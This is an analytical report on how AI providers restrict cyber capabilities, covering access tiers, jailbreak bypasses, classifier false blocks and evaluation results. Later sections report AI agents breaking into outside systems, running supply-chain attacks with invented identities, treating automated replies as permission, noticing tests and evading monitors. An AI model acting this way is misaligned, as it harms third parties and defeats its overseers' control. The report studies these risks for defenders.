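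*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, called the High cyber level vague and the Critical level extremely high. It also objected to the word "automating", since a model could make human attackers far more effective without automating their work. OpenAI, at least at first, handled the vagueness cautiously. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest to find hidden text, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. Two months later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that the model had reached that level.

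That decision led to the classifiers, the hand-over to an older model and the February Trusted Access pilot. But the rating doesn't determine how much security work a model will do for a given user. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High in August, although GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses far fewer advanced requests. The rating sets how much protection a model needs, and OpenAI can provide part of that protection by restricting who uses the model.

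### What changed when OpenAI named Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra the first model it had placed at that level.

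OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits. Astra scored 100%, but the company suspected that answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and during the test it found and used two unreported flaws in V8. In separate expert-led tests, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account administrator privileges.

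These results fit the first description of Critical well, except perhaps for its requirement of "many" critical systems. The examples in the announcement cover a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system, so extending the results to many systems relies on OpenAI's wider assessment of the model.

The rating affected OpenAI's development of Astra before it affected users. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in. It began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. Across OpenAI's models, such monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work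 it covered by roughly 20%.

OpenAI continued the Astra training and tests that met the new controls, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It strengthened the controls as work went on, judged on 1 September that they were sufficient for release, and said it would revise the framework. A strict reader of the 2025 rule might have expected OpenAI to halt all work until it had written a standard for Critical models.

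OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied Astra's release on 3 September. The main changes for ordinary users were stronger training to refuse and a second kind of monitoring. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The added monitor checks for actions the user did not authorise and can stop them. OpenAI warned that this could interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

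OpenAI also introduced a level of access below the standard one for accounts it assesses as higher risk. Astra refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from these accounts. OpenAI did not explain in either September announcement how it assesses risk, so a legitimate researcher might get less help than other unapproved users without knowing why.

Since then OpenAI has held back at least one model entirely. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and again before it moves to outside customers. GPT-6.1 Astra missed its scheduled release because OpenAI wanted more time to meet its safety standards.

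### Anthropic's comparison with other models

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, it said it wanted its cyber restrictions to block what only its strongest models could do, and it based the amount of help it allowed with finding flaws on what widely available models could do. The rules of its Cyber Verification Program do not tie any tier to a capability score. Its June announcement about Project Glasswing refers to models crossing "important capability thresholds" but does not define one for cybersecurity.

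Anthropic's biggest decision, to release Fable 5, also wasn't settled by a capability level. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The safeguards had since changed, and Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch. In these public explanations, Anthropic bases its decisions on the quality of the safeguards and the comparison with rival models, whereas OpenAI uses its High and Critical capability levels.

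A standard based on comparison with rivals stays current, but if every company uses one, a single careless release can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's framework is less exposed to this because OpenAI decides which dangers to track by considering what people could do with the tools available in about 2021. A rival's new model doesn't change that baseline, but this also means OpenAI may go on restricting abilities that attackers already have.

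### Harm, defensive value and permission

Capability levels cover only extreme outcomes. A ransomware attack on a single hospital would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but OpenAI's safeguards still apply to it. Providers need a finer measure of harm to decide about particular activities. The target matters as much as the technique. Anthropic allows an authorised penetration test of a company network under Red Team Access but reserves the same kind of test on a power grid for Specialized Access, because a mistake or a dishonest tester could do much more damage there.

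Anthropic's two blocked categories differ mainly in defensive value. Cycode, a security company in the verification programme, describes prohibited use as activity with "little to no legitimate defensive application", and high-risk dual use as activity with a clear defensive application. When both harm and defensive value are high, Anthropic has sometimes given more weight to harm, as it did in July with the antivirus evasion that red teams practise.

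Permission matters most for work that would be a crime without it. A provider can't check permission at every request, so it blocks such work by default and allows it for groups whose arrangements it has checked. For example, Anthropic asks a government red team to name its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It doesn't ask that team for the certificates or bug bounty records that a company's red team must supply, presumably because it takes for granted that a government runs a security programme.

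Finally, providers consider how much control the user has over the model. Every Enterprise customer can have Mythos scan code through Claude Security, but needs approval to give Mythos instructions directly. Anthropic limits defensive products that other companies build on its models to the work covered by Defense Access, and requires those products to retain data so that Anthropic can look for misuse. OpenAI offers a Codex plugin that scans code, investigates findings and prepares patches for a person to review. It presents Blue and Red as the route for defensive work outside the plugin.

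Suppose an electricity company suspects a flaw in the software that operates its circuit breakers. Under Anthropic's rules, any of its programmers could use a public model to search the company's own source code and write a fix. Its security team would need Defense Access to validate the flaw, and a red team would need at least Red Team Access to develop an exploit. The testers would need Specialized Access to try the attack on the grid's live systems, even with the owner's approval. No tier would let them cause a blackout. For the same flaw and model, what Anthropic allows depends on the possible damage and how much it knows about the people asking.

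### OpenAI's line in November 2026

OpenAI publishes a table of which models loosen their safeguards in which tier. It looked like this on 30 November 2026:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier supported general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
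| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Customers who already had it |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

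Blue approval therefore has different effects on different models. A hospital with Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the standard safeguards return if it switches to the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. It has to choose between the latest model and the one that will do more of its security work. It doesn't have that choice on Amazon Bedrock, where Blue applies only to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI seems to reserve loosened safeguards on its newest models for Red, then extend them to Blue as newer models arrive. This is an inference from the table, since OpenAI's help page doesn't state such a rule. GPT-6 Astra appears to be at an intermediate stage, where a Blue user gets fewer refusals only if OpenAI has already approved the whole organisation for Red. OpenAI also said in September that advanced cyber work with Astra would go first to a small group of testers and then to Blue. On 5 November, the day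 it gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers, it opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026).

Other facts fit less well. Three months after the September promise, Blue alone still left Astra's standard safeguards in place, although OpenAI had given some Blue users early access at the start of November. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the oldest specialised model in the table, has never moved down to Blue. OpenAI has kept it for existing customers and will remove it from the API on 1 February 2027. The table also covers only one date, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-6 Sol ever had the stricter treatment that GPT-6.2 Sol has now.

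Capability could explain much of the same pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical, GPT-5.6 Sol is rated High, and newer models are usually more capable, so a rule based on capability would mostly have the same results as one based on age. If OpenAI released a new but less capable model, Blue users would get it with fewer refusals immediately under the capability rule but would have to wait under the age rule. Defenders have some reason to hope that Blue will eventually cover Astra, but OpenAI has not committed to this or given a date.

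### The suspension of Fable 5

Governments can override a provider's decision about who may use a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June it received an order from the US government under export control rules. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality.

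In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI and advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic complained on 12 June that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

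Anthropic objected mainly that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, less capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked to demonstrate the exploit succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also argued that every safeguard in the industry has some weakness of this sort, so no leading company could release a model if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a product.

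This is a good argument against treating all jailbreaks alike, but it doesn't fully answer the government's worry. A method that uncovers easy flaws might also uncover difficult ones, and officials who had just learned of the bypass could not know whether it would. Anthropic's evidence that the method found only easy flaws came from its own tests. The company says it reviewed the report with the government over the following two weeks, and that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards.

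Anthropic then trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report, and says it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. It also admitted that the change caused more false blocks during routine coding (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). By its own account, the company had made Fable stricter about work that weaker models would do for anyone. Its comparison with other models would have supported leaving the safeguards alone, but it tightened them because a government had the power to keep the product off the market.

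On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for other members of Glasswing, including those abroad.

### The US government's continuing part

The suspension came ten days after a presidential order on the same subject, the Executive Order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, dated 2 June. Among other things, the order provides for a clearinghouse through which government agencies deal with software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had worked with officials for weeks while they developed the approach behind the order, but it still received the directive.

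When Fable returned, Anthropic promised to give government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks and to take part in the clearinghouse. Anthropic describes the common standard it hopes to develop with the government and other companies as voluntary, but in its June statement it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It said the directive did not meet those criteria.

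The June dispute was partly about the lack of an agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people could find it. Based on Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria. A technique that unlocked exploit writing against many targets on the first try would score high on nearly all of them and justify an immediate response. The scores would still depend on who does the testing, but companies and governments would at least be using the same four criteria.

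In October the government began reviewing every application for Anthropic's Specialized Access jointly with the company. It now helps decide on individual organisations, rather than imposing a rule on a whole class of people as it did in June. Anthropic doesn't say on its programme page what officials look for, or who decides if they and the company disagree.

OpenAI also involves officials but has not described a similar joint review. In May, it said that conversations with federal and state security leaders had informed its approach to access, and in August it planned to have government agencies test Astra. OpenAI also has legal duties to publish how it manages risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out its procedures to satisfy a California law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

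### Published criteria and company discretion

Defenders can look up much of each provider's policy in advance. OpenAI has published its definitions of High and Critical, the table of models and tiers, and its ban on unauthorised testing. Anthropic has published its categories of cyber work, the activities it forbids in every tier, and the evidence each kind of applicant needs.

The decisions that apply these criteria are much harder to check from outside. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. These people decide both whether a model has reached Critical and whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for a release, with no numerical threshold for "enough". In November OpenAI wrote only that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with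 the advisory group.

Anthropic has similar freedom to decide how large a safety margin its classifiers use and when a flaw counts as one that other models could find. Both companies can also refuse applicants who meet the listed requirements, and OpenAI says that even a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee approval.

A security team can therefore find out today that GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red and roughly what the team would have to show to apply. But it has no way to learn under what conditions OpenAI would loosen the model's restrictions for Blue, or how many of the team's ordinary requests a change to Anthropic's classifiers might block next month.

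## Whether safeguards and vetting separate defenders from attackers

Published rules show whom a provider means to help or stop, but they work only if the safeguards enforce them and the vetting keeps attackers out. The provider can test its safeguards by sending requests through them and counting how many are blocked. It can't test its vetting that way, because the attackers it most needs to count are those it has mistaken for honest applicants.

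### Anthropic's test of its tiers

When Anthropic introduced the three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program in October, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench with the safeguards set for different levels of access. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the benchmark as a set of multi-stage attacks in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. Anthropic used ten challenges and gave the model five attempts at each, or 50 trials per level. Help Net Security reports the results for the first three levels below, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports the result for the last, Specialized Access.

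| Level of access | Trials the safeguards blocked | Trials in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 (68%) |
| No safeguards | Not applicable | 67.6% |

The default safeguards stopped every trial. Defense Access does not cover simulated attacks, so under Anthropic's rules the safeguards should have stopped all 50 trials there too. Instead, the model completed four attacks, and it may have made some progress in some of the other 46 trials before it was blocked. In Red Team Access, the safeguards made no difference to the model's success. An attacker who obtained a Red Team account could run attacks like these freely until Anthropic's monitoring caught them, so almost all the protection at that level comes from vetting users and monitoring their activity.

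According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic says the results give it confidence that it can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. The results show that each tier unlocks roughly the work it is meant to. But safety also depends on who is in the tiers, which Anthropic did not test here.

The test also can't measure false blocks, because every task was an attack. A classifier that blocked all requests would have matched the default safeguards' perfect score. To find out how often Defense Access blocks legitimate work, Anthropic would have to test the same tiers on defensive tasks, such as reverse-engineering malware or tracing an intruder through server logs.

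The result is also weak evidence about attackers who adapt. The challenges were fixed in advance, whereas someone whose first prompt fails can reword it, split the work into harmless-looking pieces or open another account. The sample is also small. Even if the 50 trials had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 6%, and five attempts at the same challenge provide less information than one attempt at each of five different challenges.

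In OpenAI's comparison of its tiers, the Red model completed 95% of advanced requests and Blue only 2%. The requests included chaining exploits, bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges, according to Shivam in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*. Penetration testers and criminals both ask for these things, so the percentages can't show which refusals were false blocks.

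### A worked example with invented numbers

Attackers probably send only a small share of all security requests, which affects how any safeguard performs. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It stops 990 malicious requests and misses 10, but it also blocks 19,980 of the 999,000 legitimate requests, or about 20 for every malicious request it stops. Security professionals could reasonably complain that nearly all the blocks are mistakes, even though the provider could fairly say that the classifier stops nearly all the malicious requests.

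Now suppose the provider vets its users and lifts the block for those it approves. This removes 60% of the false blocks, leaving 7,992. The provider also approves a few attackers by mistake, and they send 1% of the malicious requests, so those 10 requests go through unblocked. The classifier screens the other 990 and misses about 10, so missed attacks rise from 10 to about 20.

The provider has spared defenders almost 12,000 false blocks in exchange for missing 10 more attacks. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the requests were for. A false block may delay a programmer by a minute or a hospital by an afternoon during a break-in. The attacker behind a missed request may get nothing useful, or may get the exploit that opens the hospital's network. An attacker who has made the effort to get approved is also more likely than most to know how to use the answer.

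The bargain gets worse quickly if vetting is less accurate. If *v* is the share of malicious requests that come from approved accounts, the number of missed attacks is 1,000 × (*v* + 0.01 × (1 − *v*)):

| Share of malicious requests from approved accounts | Missed attacks | False blocks avoided per extra missed attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 20 | about 1,200 |
| 5% | about 60 | about 240 |
| 10% | about 109 | about 120 |

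At 10%, the provider misses more than ten times as many attacks as it did without vetting. That share will grow if approved accounts are the easiest way in, because attackers who would otherwise have tried to evade the classifier will apply for access or steal it instead.

A provider can also reduce false blocks by improving the classifier. If it wrongly blocked 0.8% of legitimate requests instead of 2%, false blocks would fall to the same 7,992 without vetting or more missed attacks. Anthropic's reported 60% drop in cyber blocks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 would be an improvement of this size if most of the eliminated blocks were on legitimate requests and the safeguards are as robust as the company says.

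Less capable models can have looser safeguards too. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions on Claude Opus 5 than on Fable 5, because it had made the Opus classifiers less restrictive. Anthropic had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. The classifiers allowed the model to search source code for vulnerabilities, but still blocked penetration testing, exploit writing and searches of compiled programs.

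Better classifiers help people who never apply for access, but they can't tell a penetration tester from a criminal who sends the same words.

### How well default safeguards resist jailbreaks

The 99% in the example is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that attackers try only once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within 69 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a provider can close an account long before the 69th. But a persistent attacker may still get past a safeguard that blocks nearly all individual requests, so testers usually measure how long it takes to break a safeguard.

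Outside testers have so far broken the safeguards they were given. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement of December 2025, says that every system the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, but that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. That figure is not specific to cyber safeguards. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that robustness varied greatly between systems, which AISI usually attributed to how much effort and money each company had spent.

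Needing several hours of expert work to jailbreak a model is a real obstacle for someone who wants an exploit on impulse, but a small one for a criminal group or a state. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can skip that work until the provider fixes the flaw.

Newer cyber safeguards have also been bypassed. AISI took about ten hours to produce its jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex. Testers found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before its launch, but a narrower bypass reported by Amazon researchers led to its suspension within days. In the announcement of its October tiers, which NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética* carries in Spanish, Anthropic describes its default safeguards as conservative and says they block most malicious activity.

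OpenAI has automated much of its search for jailbreaks. In its safety document for GPT-5.6, it says it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks. It also planned to continue automated attacks on the model after release, and to reproduce and fix jailbreaks that people reported. Its stated aim was to make malicious use at scale harder, which is more achievable than stopping every attacker.

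GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test put Sol at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models. Astra's score is more credible because half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. OpenAI also tested the model without the classifiers used in deployment, so the complete system should refuse more than 91.5%. However, the score comes from a fixed list of prompts, and attackers can write new ones.

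### What a failed safeguard would release

The abilities that these safeguards restrict have grown since AISI's tests in the spring. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test that AISI published in December. AISI and the security company SpecterOps built Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional firm that does sensitive research, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The network had endpoint protection (software that looks for attacks on individual machines), signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Its builders had not planted a route for the attacker.

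The models started out connected to the network but without a password for it, and had to gain control of the research division's Windows machines. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test did not measure how well those safeguards work. Anyone can use GPT-6.2 Astra without approval under OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the test shows that a person who got fully past them would have a model that can break into a hardened network for less than the price of a cheap laptop.

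Zero Energy was in some ways easier to attack than a well-defended company. It had no security staff or automated intrusion response, one of the main Windows protections for stored passwords was off, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services sooner than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. However, AISI thought a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

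### How an approved account can go wrong

Attackers who can't get past the default safeguards may try to use an approved account. They could lie on an application, steal a defender's login, or work inside an organisation that qualified honestly. Hardware keys and short-lived credentials make theft harder but don't stop applicants who lie or employees who turn dishonest. Shared access is also a problem, because the automatic Defense Access on Anthropic's Team plan covers members whose identity and work Anthropic has never examined.

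Once such a person has access, monitoring is the main protection, but it involves a harder version of the problem in the invented example. A thief using a red team's account would make the same kinds of requests as the team but against a different target, so the provider has to find the few unauthorized operations among many authorized ones. Details outside the request might help, such as a login from an unfamiliar network or a target unconnected to the team's clients.

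An attacker can also take control of a defender's approved model without taking over the account. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a file, message or web page so that a model reading it will follow them. This is a particular danger in security work because analysts routinely give models material that criminals wrote. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against such attacks, tried 1,810 of them on Astra with its safeguards on, in coding, tool-use and computer-use tasks. According to OpenAI's system card, the estimated chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with Astra's lower rate, an attacker who can plant 15 documents would have roughly one chance in twelve of redirecting the model. Gray Swan did not test the more permissive cyber models, which might do better or worse.

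No benchmark can measure *v* in the example. Graham Helton's ransomware test and the approval of AppSec Santa in under four hours raised doubts about Anthropic's early programme, but neither involved a dishonest applicant. To estimate *v*, an outsider would need the provider's records of approved accounts that thieves took over, that members shared improperly or that the provider closed for abuse. Even those records would omit any attacker whom monitoring had not caught.

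### When the model leaves the authorised scope

Vetting can establish that a user is honest and has permission to test a network, but it can't ensure that the model stays inside that network. An AI agent working alone for hours makes many choices that nobody reviews, and if its assigned target proves too difficult, the agent may look for another route through someone else's systems.

AI models have already broken into outside organisations' systems during several tests. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses for released models to measure the agents' cyber abilities. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its evaluations, after a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. Anthropic says the models had their usual safety training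 but ran without the classifiers and monitoring used for public releases.

AISI had its own incident while running one cyber challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had disabled the OpenAI model's cyber classifiers.

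Anthropic argues that this kind of behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and that its production safeguards would add a layer of defence. These arguments are much less reassuring when the user is a Red Team member, who does tell Claude to carry out attacks and for whom Anthropic has loosened the classifiers.

### OpenAI's honeypot test

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would cheat in the same way. The test was based on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model earns points by exploiting a vulnerable program and retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and put a second copy of the flag in a honeypot, a nearby decoy system that the model had no permission to attack, such as an internal store of software packages. The honeypot was much easier to break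 into than the real target, so a model trying only to get the flag would have good reason to attack it.

At its highest effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, but it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. In November, OpenAI reported that its specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, stayed within bounds in 99.93% of runs, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, which relays The Verge's reporting, gives the failure rates as under 1% and about 5%.

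GPT-5.6-Cyber was built on GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it failed about a tenth as often as Sol did in September. OpenAI may have used different tasks or settings for the two launches, so it is safer to compare only results from the same launch.

The cyber models' scores also have a more serious weakness. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulated evaluation modelled on the Hugging Face incident. If so, the 99.93% score may partly measure how well the model learned to avoid one familiar mistake. OpenAI says it did not build honeypots into Astra's training, which makes Astra's clean record more informative about new situations. But OpenAI cautions that two planted services in a hacking contest provide limited evidence about other work.

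### AISI's contrasting result

AISI tested a pre-release version of the same Astra model and got a very different result. It gave the model difficult cyber challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, with other language models producing the responses to Astra's commands. The cyber classifiers were off.

Astra often turned to a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that the target will later install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, while Astra's rate was 29.2%. Astra had behaved far better than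 Sol on OpenAI's honeypot test, so a model can evidently learn to avoid one forbidden shortcut and still take another.

Clearer instructions made Astra go out of bounds much less often. In the results that AISI supplied for OpenAI's system card, it did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. An approved tester can apply this by listing the permitted systems and stating that everything else is forbidden. A firm that runs thousands of tests can still expect some rare failures.

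Astra also tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time, which the older models never did. But AISI had set up an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. A company that leaves an agent to work overnight could create the same situation by accident.

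AISI tested without OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are designed to block this behaviour, so the test exaggerates the danger for ordinary users. It is closer to the conditions of a Daybreak Red customer, for whom OpenAI has loosened the safeguards, though OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever it uses tools.

### Models that notice the test

Both results are hard to interpret because a model may detect that it is being tested. It may then leave a honeypot alone but attack a similar system in real use, so OpenAI's score could make the model look safer than it is. AISI's result could instead overstate the danger, because a model may attack freely if it classifies its surroundings as fake and therefore harmless to attack.

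Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. The test would be much weaker evidence about real networks if Astra attacked only when it correctly believed it was in a simulation, but models can misjudge this. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies had said that parts of their environment were simulated and then taken out-of-scope actions there. AISI concluded that Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

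Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

To get closer to real use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Astra took a seriously unwanted action in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tasks. The rates of serious misbehaviour are low, but these were ordinary programming tasks, and security testing gives a model many more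 reasons to look for secret keys.

Providers rely on monitoring to catch what training and instructions fail to prevent, and monitoring partly depends on reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating thoughts, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to try. OpenAI says that if this trend continues in later models, it would soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

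## Whether early access leaves defenders ahead

Anthropic gave Project Glasswing's members its strongest model so that they could repair software before attackers had a comparable one. Finding a flaw protects users only after someone has confirmed that it is real, reported it to the software's maintainers and written a patch, and users have installed the patch. The largest published numbers cover only how many flaws were found, and most of them come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

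### What Glasswing's partners found

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026, according to figures Anthropic published in October. Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. Help Net Security reports that more than 33,000 of these flaws are rated high or critical, about a quarter of the total.

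The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of them, so Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Five times the partners' count would be about 645,000 flaws. The published total is very probably too low, since partners outside the survey must have found some flaws too, but the factor of five is much less certain. About 150 of Glasswing's roughly 200 members joined only in June, so they had just a few weeks with the model before the count ended. Partners with impressive results may also have been more willing to share them.

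Companies also define vulnerabilities differently, and a combined total hides this. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems in the first weeks of the programme and rated 400 of them high or critical. A company that records only flaws an attacker could reach would report far fewer than one that records every weakness. Still, Cloudflare's team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do, and several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

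By late May, independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but judged only 1,094 of those to be high or critical, so the model had overrated nearly a third of the real flaws.

### How many open-source flaws reached a fix

Anthropic publishes running totals for its open-source scans, so outsiders can follow the flaws it finds from discovery to repair. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to maintainers, who had fixed 97. Of the 530 most serious flaws reported, maintainers had fixed 75.

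Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Many reports were recent, and researchers by convention give maintainers 90 days before making a flaw public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. It also conceded that it was adding work to an already overloaded system.

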